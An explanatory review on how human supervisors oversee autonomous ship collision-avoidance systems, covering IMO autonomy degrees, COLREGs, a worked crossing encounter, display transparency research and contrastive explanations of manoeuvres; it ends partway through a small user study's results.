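# Transparency, information overload and operator detachment in the human supervision of autonomous ships

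## How people and machines share decisions on an autonomous ship

An autonomous ship is a vessel that can perform some or all of its navigation without human action. Regulators call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets safety rules for international shipping, defines a MASS as a ship which can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree" (*Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, 2026). That wording is broad. Autopilots have held ships on a set course for about a century, but those ships are not called autonomous. Collision-avoidance systems are newer. Their software detects another ship, calculates whether the two will collide, selects an avoiding manoeuvre and, on some vessels, steers the ship through it.

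A human supervisor watches this software, and may overrule it, from the ship's bridge or a remote operations centre, usually a control room ashore. How much the supervisor has to know, and how quickly, depends on how the supervisor and the software divide the work.

### Degrees of autonomy

The IMO named four degrees of autonomy in 2018, when it began checking which of its rules would obstruct autonomous ships. The table follows the wording in IMO's *Autonomous shipping*.

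| Degree | Where control lies | Who is on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | On board, with some operations automated and at times unsupervised | Seafarers, ready to take control |
| Two | At another location | Seafarers, available to take control |
| Three | At another location | Nobody |
| Four | In the ship's operating system, which makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Not specified |

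The shipowners' association BIMCO points out in *Autonomous Ships* that the numbered degrees are not a hierarchy and that one ship can use several in a single voyage. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) describe the typical case in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, where automation handles the open-sea passage with little human intervention and people take a much larger part in the port approach. The MASS Code, the non-mandatory safety code that the IMO adopted in May 2026, dropped ship-wide degrees and treats each function separately. Shipping Australia (2026) explains that this is because one function may be autonomous while another is under remote operation and another still needs people on board.

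The degrees remain common shorthand, but they don't clearly separate steering a ship from shore from watching it steer itself, a difference that matters a good deal for the person in the control room. Degrees two and three both describe a "remotely controlled" ship, which could mean either arrangement.

### Remote control and remote supervision

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes remote control from remote supervision. In remote control, the operator steers the vessel in real time. In remote supervision, the vessel navigates itself, and the operator monitors it and intervenes only when needed. If the data link is lost, a remotely controlled ship has nobody steering it, while a remotely supervised ship can keep navigating but the operator can't stop it from making a mistake.

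Supervision comes in two forms. A backup operator follows the incoming information and judges whether to take over, while a passive-control operator stands by until the system requests help. Passive control is much less tiring and frees the operator for other work, but it relies on the system to detect when it needs help. If the software misclassifies a fishing boat as a wave echo, the error will not trigger a request.

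*A systematic literature review of Human-Machine Cooperation in Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Xiang, Blanco-Davis and colleagues, October 2025) describes the operators of degree-three ships as backups who continuously watch the ship's status and surroundings from shore and take control when necessary. Most research on transparency, trust and detachment concerns this kind of supervision, whether the supervisor is ashore or on the bridge.

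### Ships in service in 2026, and who watches them

Large cargo ships that cross oceans without a crew are still some way off. In May 2026 the IMO described the number of crewless or remotely operated ships as limited, but reported a growing number of successful trials (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). The current market is for smaller craft. Reiner's *Autonomy Offshore* (2026) describes uncrewed surface vessels that already survey seabeds, inspect cables and monitor wind farms.

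Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel, maps and inspects the seabed with nobody on board while operators run it from shore. The all-electric *Marit* was also built to sail without a crew, across the Oslofjord in Norway. According to Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, it still carried two people in July 2026, pending final approval, and they could take control if necessary.

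In the Middle East, the survey and data company Ocean Infinity runs coastal surveillance with several uncrewed vessels at once. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People*, its president of data services, Haagensen (2026), describes operators in an onshore control centre who monitor the vessels and intervene when required. The cable-survey business of OMS Group opened a similar centre in Singapore in September 2026, where certified master mariners are in charge of the vessels, according to the company announcement in MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026). These are the companies' own accounts, and they show who works in the control rooms but not how well those people perform.

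On large merchant ships, the supervisor is normally still the officer on the bridge. Most recent ventures in AI navigation aim only to assist the bridge team, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. The shipowner Polaris Shipping is going further by evaluating a bridge without people for open-ocean passages.

### Why projects keep a supervisor

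People remain involved partly for technical and legal reasons. Xiang and colleagues consider fully autonomous ships unlikely in the short term and find that current development concentrates on degrees two and three. Even for degree four, Zhang and colleagues expect people to remain as a backup for when automation fails. The MASS Code also gives a human master overall responsibility for the ship at all times, whether on board or not.

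The business case also supports keeping a human supervisor, but it spreads that person's attention across several ships. Shipping is short of officers, and Krogness cites a 2021 industry report that estimated a deficit of around 89,000 by 2026. Moving the job ashore widens the pool of recruits. Håvard Nordahl, a researcher at the Norwegian institute SINTEF Ocean, argues that the larger gain comes when one crew can oversee several vessels.

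Supporters of autonomy often begin their case with human error, and Zhang and colleagues report estimates that attribute 89% to 96% of collisions to it. These estimates are weaker support than they seem, because accident records leave out the collisions that people prevented, for example when an officer noticed something odd and slowed down. People also still make errors when they supervise a ship, but in different situations.

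Some lawyers find this arrangement contradictory. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* points out that the Code defines "autonomous" by the absence of human intervention but also requires human oversight. The definition applies to particular processes or equipment under specified conditions, while the oversight requirement applies to the operation of the ship, which resolves much of the contradiction. A practical difficulty remains because the supervisor takes no part in most decisions but must be ready to take over any of them.

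### One decision cycle

A collision-avoidance system senses its surroundings, assesses risk, chooses a manoeuvre and executes it, many times a minute. Someone plans the voyage before this begins, and people have strong control at the planning stage. Under the MASS Code, the navigation system should be unable to use a voyage plan, or a change to one, until the master has approved it.

Radar gives the range and bearing of objects around the ship. The automatic identification system (AIS), a radio broadcast from other ships, supplies their identity, position, course and speed. Cameras and laser scanners help to classify what is nearby. Software merges these streams into one track for each object. A supervisor on the bridge can spot a kayak through the window that the software has missed, but a supervisor ashore sees only the sensor data that the ship transmits. The data travels mostly by satellite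 on the open sea and partly by coastal radio or 5G near land.

To assess the risk of collision, the system calculates how close each ship it tracks will pass and when, and compares the results with limits its designers set. It also works out which collision rule applies. The supervisor can correct the system's assessment at this point, for example by identifying a slow target as a trawler with its nets out, which changes the duties that apply.

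**Choosing a manoeuvre.** The system generates possible changes of course and speed, rejects those that lead towards land or another ship, and ranks the rest. The supervisor's authority over the result depends on the design. Under an approval arrangement, the system proposes a manoeuvre and waits for consent. Under a veto arrangement, it announces the manoeuvre and carries it out unless the supervisor stops it in time. The engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank put these on neighbouring steps of the ten-level scale of automation that they published in 1978, but the difference is large when the supervisor does nothing, because the ship then stays on its old course under approval and makes the turn under veto. The MASS Code's provisions on collision avoidance do not prescribe either arrangement.

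**Executing.** The autopilot turns the ship while the system checks that the passing distance is opening as predicted, then returns the ship to its route. The supervisor can still take over, and IMO specifies an override for this that is simple to operate, independent of the system it controls and immediate in effect. The supervisor needs longer, however, to gain the understanding required to use the controls.

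### Situation awareness

That understanding is called situation awareness, and its standard definition, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley, has three levels. Level 1 is perceiving what is around, such as a ship off the bow. Level 2 is understanding what it means, for example that our courses cross and we are the one that has to move. Level 3 is projecting what comes next, such as where both ships will be in ten minutes if neither turns.

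Each level depends on the one below but does not automatically follow from it. A supervisor can see every target on a chart display without understanding which ones matter. Song and colleagues apply the term to machines as well as people, which is useful because their assessments can differ. For example, the software may project a safe passage while the supervisor projects a collision, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

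### Give way, stand on

Level 2 at sea depends heavily on the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions. They distinguish three encounters between two power-driven ships in sight of one another. Ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard (right). A ship overtaking another keeps clear of it. When two ships cross with a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its own starboard side gives way.

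The give-way ship must take early and substantial action to keep well clear and, if circumstances allow, must avoid crossing ahead of the stand-on ship. The stand-on ship must hold its course and speed so that the give-way ship can predict where it will be. But it may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action, and it must manoeuvre once the two are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision by its own action.

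Officers learn to apply these rules over years at sea, but a programmer has to turn them into numbers, and the regulations contain hardly any. Avoiding action must result in passing at a "safe distance", but the rules give no figure, and no single figure would suit every situation. A mile may be uncomfortably close for two tankers in fog on the open ocean, yet in a harbour approach it may be more than the channel allows. The right distance also depends on how fast each ship can turn and what other traffic is nearby. "Early" and "substantial" raise the same problem. The stand-on ship's permission to act is even harder to encode, because it depends on judging what another crew is failing to do.

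The COLREGs also describe encounters mostly in pairs. In a busy strait, a ship may have to give way to one neighbour and stand on for another at the same moment, with no course that satisfies both duties. Xiang and colleagues list modelling the COLREGs and avoiding several ships at once among the open challenges. The new MASS Code also sets no numerical thresholds, stating that decisions to alter course or speed should be "timely". Designers therefore choose the thresholds, so two systems can turn at different moments even when each follows the rules as its makers interpret them, and a competent supervisor may disagree with either.

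### A crossing encounter, worked through

In a simple example, own ship (the vessel being navigated) heads north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another ship, 3 miles north and 3 miles east of it, heads west at the same speed.

Navigators describe the danger with two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance between the ships if both hold their present course and speed, and the time until then is the TCPA. Let r be the other ship's position relative to own ship and v its velocity relative to own ship, each written as an east component and a north component. Then:

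TCPA = −(r·v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

Here r = (3, 3) miles. The other ship's velocity is (−12, 0) knots and own ship's is (0, 12), so v = (−12, −12). Since r·v is −72 and |v|² is 288, the TCPA is 0.25 hours, or 15 minutes. In that time the relative position changes by (−3, −3) miles to (0, 0), so the CPA is zero and the ships collide. An officer without a computer would recognise the coming collision from the compass, because the other ship stays on a bearing of exactly north-east while it appears larger and larger.

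The other ship is to starboard, so own ship gives way. The other ship has own ship on its port (left) side and stands on. The next table gives the CPA for several actions, both if own ship acts at once and if it acts with 6 minutes left. The figures assume instant changes of course or speed. Real ships would do somewhat worse, and a heavy ship trying to slow down would do much worse.

| Own ship's action | CPA, acting at once | CPA, acting with 6 minutes left |
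|---|---|---|
| Holds course and speed | 0 miles | 0 miles |
| Turns 30° to starboard | 1.1 miles | 0.4 miles |
| Turns 60° to starboard | 2.1 miles | 0.8 miles |
| Turns 30° to port | 1.1 miles | 0.4 miles |
| Halves its speed | 1.3 miles | 0.5 miles |

The two 30° turns have the same CPA, but the starboard turn takes own ship behind the other vessel, while the port turn takes it across the other's bow, which the give-way ship should avoid. A supervisor who sees only the predicted passing distance cannot tell whether a manoeuvre follows the rules.

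Delay also makes a turn less effective. Suppose the system proposes the 30° starboard turn straight away but waits for approval, and the supervisor is busy for nine minutes. With six minutes left, the ships are 1.7 miles apart, and any given turn yields only two-fifths of the clearance it would have given at the start. The 30° turn now clears the other ship by 0.4 miles instead of 1.1, and a sharper one may be necessary. Under a veto arrangement, the ship would have turned on time. That would have been better unless the software had missed a small boat to starboard, in which case the supervisor would have had only the few seconds or minutes between the announcement and the turn to prevent an accident.

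## Transparency: what the system shows and what supervisors gain from it

In the crossing encounter, the supervisor had a few minutes at most to judge whether the system's 30° turn was safe. Watching the ship does not help much, because a sound plan and a bad one look the same from outside until the turn begins. The supervisor needs to see some of what the software has detected and decided, such as the ships it has found, the rule it is applying and the course it is about to steer.

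### What counts as transparency

Transparency means showing the supervisor what the system perceives, has decided and will do. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written mainly with military operations in mind, uses a 2003 definition by Mica Endsley and two co-authors, "the understandability and predictability of the system". A system can fill the screen with sensor readings and still fail to meet this definition if the supervisor can't work out what the ship will do next. Experimenters control what the screen shows, then measure whether supervisors understand the system.

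Engineers also use "transparency" in nearly the opposite sense. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, distinguish "seeing-into" from "seeing-through". A remote-control link is transparent in the seeing-through sense when its delay is so short and its picture so good that the operator seems to steer the ship directly. Research on supervision uses the seeing-into sense, because the supervisor of a ship that steers itself needs the automation to be visible.

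An **explanation** is an account of why the system chose one action rather than another. Endsley, in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, separates it from transparency mainly by time. Transparency concerns the present and near future, while explanation mostly covers past actions and helps people build a mental model, their lasting idea of how the system works. In the crossing encounter, showing the planned track is transparency, because the supervisor can still stop the turn. An account of why the system turned instead of slowing down is an explanation, and it may be more useful after the watch than during it.

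The boundary is not sharp, since a live display can also show some of the system's reasoning. Marking the other ship as a collision risk shows the supervisor why own ship must act, but not why it should turn rather than slow down. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) address the second question with contrastive explanations, which compare the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative.

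Researchers also disagree about how much to show live. The National Academies committee reports one view that real-time displays are more necessary when systems keep learning, because what operators learned in training goes out of date. The opposing view is that people in demanding operations have no attention to spare for how the software works and should study it beforehand or in a debriefing. A single ship three miles away in open water leaves time to read a live display, but a supervisor with several ships in traffic may not have that time.

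**Interpretability.** An algorithm is interpretable if its engineers can trace how the inputs lead to the output, which is easy for a short list of rules and very hard for a large neural network. Interpretability has little bearing on what a supervisor sees. Engineers may be able to audit every step of a rule-based system that shows the supervisor only a rudder angle. A neural network that nobody can fully trace may feed a display that clearly marks each ship and its type, so the supervisor can see that the software has labelled a trawler as a tanker without knowing why.

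**Signalling to other ships.** *Autonomous ships and the COLREGS* (2019) applies the term "automation transparency" to an autonomous ship's interaction with nearby crewed ships, where the main aim is for the autonomous ship to behave like any other. In a crossing, the officer on the other ship wants to know that the autonomous ship will turn to starboard, and when, but has little use for its sensor status or the manoeuvres it rejected.

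### Two ways to grade a display

To compare how transparent displays are, researchers most often use the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues developed for the US Army in 2014. In this literature, an "agent" is software or a robot that pursues goals with some independence, such as a collision-avoidance system.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, set out three levels:

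- Level 1 gives the agent's current state, goals and plans.
- Level 2 gives its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
- Level 3 gives the outcome it predicts, the chance of success and the uncertainty in the prediction.

These levels follow Endsley's perception, understanding and projection. Each level of a person's awareness builds on the one below it, but Chen and colleagues treat the levels of transparency as independent because a designer can show a forecast without the reasoning behind it.

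The model places uncertainty at level 3, but the National Academies committee says it enters at every stage. In the crossing encounter, radar and AIS may give different positions for the other ship. The software may be unable to tell reliably whether that ship is a freighter or a trawler, and nobody can be certain that it will hold its course. A supervisor would want to know which of these is in doubt, because a camera image might settle the ship's type but would not show what its crew will do next.

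Van de Merwe's scale starts from the steps that the software goes through. *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2023) organises the supervisor's information by the four stages of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's (2000) model of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. To find out what belongs under each stage, van de Merwe observed and interviewed 11 navigators for his doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

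The display presents these steps in reverse. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, in *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (June 2023), reason that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. Their minimum display therefore shows the decision and the planned action. A second layer adds the analysis behind the decision, and a third adds the input data. The display does not show everything by default because that would probably overburden the supervisor.

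### The crossing encounter on the screen

The published display shows a head-on meeting where own ship plans a 12° turn to starboard. The same elements would work in the crossing encounter, where own ship makes the 30° starboard turn immediately. The next table classifies these elements, and the forecasts that SAT calls for, on both scales.

| What the supervisor would see | SAT level | Van de Merwe's layer |
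|---|---|---|
| Planned track for the next 18 minutes, starting with the turn, and "GW" for give way | 1 | Decision |
| Present and next course and speed: north, then 030°, at 12 knots | 1 | Decision |
| The other ship in red, labelled as crossing and as a motor vessel, with CPA 0 miles and TCPA 15 minutes | 2 | Analysis |
| The directions in which own ship can manoeuvre over the next six minutes | 2 | Analysis |
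| Predicted result: own ship passes behind the other at 1.1 miles, in about 12 minutes | 3 | No separate layer |
| How far that prediction could be out, for example if the other ship alters course | 3 | No separate layer |
| Every tracked object with its type, and the status of the sensors | 1 | Input data |

Some items could fit more than one level. The CPA, for example, could belong to level 3 because it is a prediction, or to level 2 because it is the reason for the turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that experimenters have interpreted the SAT levels differently, which may explain some of the inconsistent results.

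The scales differ most in where they place sensor data and forecasts. SAT experiments include what the agent perceives in level 1, but van de Merwe's display adds it last. SAT also has a separate level for forecasts. Van de Merwe's scheme shows the planned track ahead but has no separate layer for the predicted result.

The choice of layers affects which errors a supervisor can catch. Suppose the software has missed a small boat to starboard. It would plan the same turn, so the decision layer would look exactly as it does in the table. The input layer could reveal the error because it draws a green circle around each tracked object on the radar picture. An echo without a circle may be something that the radar has detected but the software has not tracked. If the boat is too small to return an echo, a supervisor ashore could find it only through another sensor, such as a camera.

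### What navigators gained

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports the main test of van de Merwe's layers. In the experiment, 34 navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations with two levels of complexity. In the researchers' earlier design work, high complexity meant that obstacles ruled out some of own ship's manoeuvres, while low complexity left it free to turn in any direction. The experiment also used four levels of transparency, which varied how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input.

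Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension at every level of transparency, except that transparency offset the effect on level 2 awareness, so the navigators still understood the system's reasoning in complex traffic.

However, navigators took longer to comprehend the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. This is compatible with the finding on workload, since people can spend longer on a fuller display without feeling more strained if they are not rushed. At sea they may be rushed, and the researchers advise care in time-critical applications.

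In the crossing encounter, each minute of delay reduces the clearance from the 30° turn by about 0.07 miles, or 135 metres. Ten extra seconds of reading would therefore reduce it by a little over 20 metres out of 2 kilometres, a small loss in exchange for understanding the plan. The same ten seconds matter more in a narrow channel, or when a supervisor has to read several such displays in turn.

In a 2023 experiment, Madsen and colleagues gave seven senior deck-officer students only a proposed route, drawn as a dotted red line on a second chart display, to find out whether the traffic itself would make the suggestion understandable. For their 2025 study, *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues developed transparency layers from labels, diagrams and simulations. The study took place in a ship simulator, with both nautical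 students and licensed navigators.

They measured awareness with the situation awareness global assessment technique, or SAGAT. The experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the screens and asks participants what is happening and what will happen next, then checks the answers against the simulator.

Participants preferred the layers that support level 3 awareness. Madsen's slides *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance* (October 2024) also list better level 3 awareness among the benefits and describe the system's projection as the most important element. But the layers did not improve awareness equally at all three levels, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

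This uneven result is partly consistent with the 2024 experiment, where the benefit also varied by level, since transparency offset complexity only for understanding. A forecast could help at one level and not another because it shows the navigator where the ships will be in ten minutes but gives no particular reason to look for a ship it leaves out.

The passivity is harder to interpret. If the system's manoeuvre is sound, leaving it alone is the right decision, and a navigator who understands the plan may have good reason to do less. But a navigator who has stopped forming an independent view would do the same, and the two would act differently only when the system was wrong. A clear forecast makes it easier to stop forming an independent view because it supplies the answer.

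*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak et al., 2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students between December 2025 and April 2026. About half of the 66 complete responses came from captains and officers of the watch. Respondents assessed prepared encounters on their own, then saw them again with the output of a "maritime assistant", which included scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced its decision. They found the output easy to understand, rating it 4.1 out of 5 on average, but typically disagreed that it had changed what they intended to do.

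The output may still have been useful. The assistant's decisions were always correct and the respondents' assessments mostly were too, so they had little reason to change their minds. The survey can show that people found the display clear, but not that it would help them correct the software's mistakes or their own.

### How the supervisor's task changes the benefit

There are few maritime experiments, so the 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues is useful for comparison. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17 that reported experiments, dated between 2014 and the first days of 2021. Just over half came from the military and none from ship navigation. The next table gives the results by type of task, with the closest matching task on an autonomous ship.

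| Participant's task | Studies | Effect of more transparency | Closest match at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Better decisions on which proposals to accept, no added workload, mixed response times | Approving each manoeuvre |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Moderately positive for awareness, workload and performance, with exceptions | Holding a veto |
| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear, with very little data on performance | A quiet passage with nothing to decide |

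The benefit is clearest when people have a specific proposal to judge. In a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, described by the National Academies committee, adding the agent's reasoning to the display increased correct use of its recommendations by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty information increased correct use by only another 2%, but correct rejection by another 14%. Correct rejection matters more for a ship's supervisor, who is there to stop bad manoeuvres and doesn't need to intervene in sound ones.

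Supervisors of autonomous ships are likely to spend much of their time monitoring, the task for which the evidence on transparency is weakest. Participants in the monitoring studies did not have to intervene, so the experimenters had little performance to measure.

Chen and colleagues describe one such study, a 2017 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues. Participants watched for threats in a virtual environment while monitoring a robot that carried supplies for an infantry squad. Each participant used four displays. The first showed level 1 information, and the next three added, in turn, the main reason for the robot's actions, its forecasts and its uncertainty.

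Participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display included forecasts. Adding uncertainty information brought no further gain, and workload did not differ between the displays. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for 6% to 7% of the variation in those awareness scores (η² between 0.06 and 0.07).

### Why the results differ

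Part of the disagreement comes from how awareness was measured. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite one study that found a benefit with SAGAT but none with a questionnaire in which participants rated their own awareness. Such ratings may reflect confidence more than awareness. Only nine of the 17 studies measured awareness.

The participants also differed. Twelve of the 17 studies used people without expertise in the task, mostly university students or local residents, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. It is hard to say which way the lack of expertise biases the results. Novices may gain more than experts because the display gives them knowledge that experts already have, or less because using the display takes experience. The two maritime experiments have the advantage of using navigators, although some of Madsen's participants were still students.

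The kind of automation may matter more than either. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments with licensed nuclear power plant operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the displays showed its activity next to those components. Transparency helped operators respond faster, detect more deviations and achieve more of their goals, and it reduced their perceived workload.

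In the third experiment, the automation took over whole procedures, such as starting up the plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators' awareness and workload did not change, but they detected fewer deviations. They may have lacked the capacity to follow both the plant and the automation, or the extra displays may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

A collision-avoidance system plans and carries out the whole manoeuvre, so it is closer to the automation in the third experiment, which is a reason for caution about the benefits at sea. But that experiment changed both the kind of automation and the placement of the information, so it can't show which change caused the poor result. The display that van de Merwe and colleagues designed for ships puts most of its information on the radar picture, where a navigator is already looking. Its positive results in 2024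 are some evidence that placement matters, but ships and power plants differ in too many other ways for that evidence to be conclusive.

In all 17 studies, each step up in transparency added information to what the display already showed. None of them tested a forecast without the reasoning behind it, even though Chen's levels are meant to be independent. A display with only the plan and its predicted result would be worth testing at sea, because Madsen's participants preferred forecasts and van de Merwe's navigators took longer when they saw the reasoning. Such a display might keep much of the benefit and save time, but it might also make passivity worse, since the supervisor would see a reassuring outcome without the grounds for it.

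### From prepared situations to a live watch

Prepared situations allow a fair comparison of displays because every navigator faces the same traffic and the researchers know the correct answers in advance. To prepare for the 2024 experiment, van de Merwe and colleagues had a navy-certified navigator build 70 situations in a desktop simulator. Two other navigators then spent a day and a half checking whether the situations were realistic and whether own ship had to give way or stand on.

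The study left out some of the hardest cases to keep the situations comparable. Own ship was in conflict with only one other ship at a time and never had to give way and stand on simultaneously. The study also excluded bad weather and technical failures. Supervisors may need the most help in these conditions, because the COLREGs do not fully resolve conflicting duties, and sensors are least dependable in bad weather or after equipment fails.

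The task in the 2024 experiment was also narrower than supervision. Participants knew that there was a situation to interpret, and the researchers measured how well and how quickly they understood the system. A supervisor on watch must first notice that something needs attention, perhaps after hours in which nothing did, then understand the plan, judge whether it is wrong and, if so, stop it in time. Transparency could improve understanding a great deal and still prevent few accidents if supervisors look too late or fail to stop a bad plan. Zhang and colleagues find that unsafe human control actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies, which depend heavily on noticing the problem, judging the plan and intervening in time.

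Madsen's simulator comes closer to a real watch, but participants in a simulator still expect something to happen before the session ends. A more demanding test would begin with a long quiet period and then present some correct manoeuvres and some faulty ones, such as a turn towards a boat that the software has not detected. Researchers could then count how many faulty manoeuvres supervisors stopped with each display and how many correct ones they interrupted.

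## How a collision-avoidance system can explain a manoeuvre

In the crossing encounter, a supervisor who would have slowed down has reason to object to the 30° starboard turn, since halving the speed would give slightly more clearance. The supervisor wants to know why the turn is better than slowing down, and the planned track does not show this.

Jose and colleagues cite work in philosophy and social science which suggests that people usually want this kind of comparison when they ask for an explanation. "Why did it turn?" often means "why did it turn rather than do what I expected?" An officer who expected the ship to hold its course needs to hear about the danger of collision. One who expected a turn to port already knows about the danger and needs to hear about the rules. A comparison needs to include only the reasons for choosing one option over the other, whereas a full causal account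 would cover every tracked ship, the autopilot's settings and all the planner's calculations.

Researchers have seldom tested such comparisons, even for cars. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf, in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 studies of explanations in autonomous vehicles, published between 2015 and early 2023. Sixteen used ordinary "why" explanations and only two used contrastive ones.

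### From candidate tracks to one sentence

The method that Jose and colleagues published in April 2026 works with a planner that Tor Arne Johansen and two co-authors described in 2016. The planner creates candidate trajectories by adding a fixed change of course and speed to the autopilot's settings. One candidate might turn 30° to starboard at full speed, and another might hold the present course at half speed. The planner simulates each candidate against the predicted movements of the other ships, adds up its penalties and picks the one with the lowest total. The ship follows that trajectory for five seconds before the planner starts again.

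If S is the traffic situation, τ a candidate trajectory and f a single cost, then:

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

τ* = the candidate with the lowest φ(S, τ)

The planner uses seven costs. One measures the risk of collision with moving obstacles, two concern the COLREGs, two penalise departures from the autopilot's course and speed, and two penalise changes from the previous course and speed. Because the planner adds them, an engineer can split any total into parts that a navigator can understand.

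The software then compares the chosen trajectory τ* with two others. The first is the nominal trajectory, which the ship would follow if the planner did not interfere with the autopilot. The second is an alternative that a navigator might prefer. To find it, the software takes the candidates with a particular characteristic, such as a port turn or a lower speed, and picks the one the planner ranks best. This way, τ* is compared with a sensible port turn rather than an absurd one. In the study, the researchers chose the characteristic for each encounter by hand.

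For each alternative τ′, the software finds the costs on which the chosen trajectory does better, then selects the one with the largest improvement:

F_exp = every f for which f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′)

f_exp = the f in F_exp that minimises f(S, τ*) − f(S, τ′)

The supervisor sees only this one reason, so there is little to read. A collision cost of 20 would mean nothing to a navigator, so the software replaces the cost with a familiar measure and inserts it into a prepared sentence. For example, it gives collision risk as the CPA and a COLREGs cost as the number of the rule.

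The operator also needs the explanation before the ship turns, so the software simulates all the ships forward in five-second steps until the planner first departs from the autopilot's settings, and then explains that future decision.

### The crossing encounter with costs

The costs below are invented, and they merge the planner's seven costs into three.

| Candidate | Collision risk | COLREGs | Deviation | Total |
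|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns 30° to starboard | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Keeps course | 20 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Turns 30° to port | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |

The starboard turn has the lowest total, so the planner chooses it. Both turns have a CPA of 1.1 miles, but the port turn has the higher collision risk because it leaves less room for error. If own ship made 10 knots instead of 12, the CPA would fall to 0.4 miles after a port turn and rise to 1.3 miles after a starboard turn.

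Subtracting the costs of each alternative from those of the starboard turn gives the explanations:

| Compared with | Collision risk | COLREGs | Deviation | Reason shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping course | −18 | −5 | +3 | Collision risk |
| Turning to port | −2 | −6 | 0 | COLREGs |

In nautical terms, the first explanation might be, "The starboard turn passes the other ship at 1.1 miles, while the present course passes it at 0 miles." The second might be, "A port turn conflicts with Rule 15" (the crossing rule).

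### Real causes and plausible stories

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the action, and plausible if the reader finds it convincing. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful can mislead a supervisor, who has no easy way to recognise it.

The contrastive method does well on this test because it takes its reasons from the same numbers that decided the manoeuvre. But the largest difference between two options does not always decide the choice. In both comparisons in the example, the planner would have made the same choice without the reason it displayed. Without collision risk, the starboard turn has a cost of 3 and keeping course has a cost of 5, so the ship still turns. Without the COLREGs, the starboard turn has a cost of 5 and the port turn has a cost of 7, so the ship still turns to starboard.

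This could mislead a supervisor who has grounds to disregard that reason. Suppose the other ship has agreed by radio to let own ship pass ahead. The supervisor reads that the port turn conflicts with Rule 15, decides that the agreement resolves the conflict, and concludes that nothing else counts against turning to port. But the planner also rated that turn as riskier, which the display did not show. A second line showing the next-largest difference would help, though it would give the supervisor more to read.

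The explanation gives only points in favour of the chosen manoeuvre, because the method excludes every cost on which it does worse. In this example, that hides only the deviation of 3, which few supervisors would mind. With different costs, it could hide a close pass that the planner accepted to stay near its route. Whenever the chosen trajectory has a lower total cost than the alternative, at least one of its individual costs must also be lower, so the method can always give the supervisor a reason for the choice, even when the plan is bad.

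Suppose again that the software has failed to detect a small boat to starboard. The collision cost of the starboard turn stays at 2, and both explanations stay the same. If the planner had tracked the boat and raised that cost to 30, the starboard turn would have totalled 33, and the planner would have chosen the port turn, which totalled 13. Both explanations describe the planner's calculation accurately, but the calculation is wrong because it leaves out the boat.

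Telling people about the automation's limits may help more with such errors. Ranjan and colleagues cite a 2018 driving study by Liu and colleagues, in which people who had the system's limits explained to them reacted better and steered more safely when it failed to act. For a ship, that could mean telling the supervisor that small wooden boats often return no radar echo. This information does not explain a turn, but it is useful to have before one.

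### Four officers, four encounters

Jose and colleagues tried their explanations on four experienced mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched simulator videos of four encounters and accepted or declined the manoeuvre the system proposed. The first two encounters involved one other ship and the last two several. Participants could pause and rewind, and each session lasted 30 to 45 minutes.

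| Trial | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

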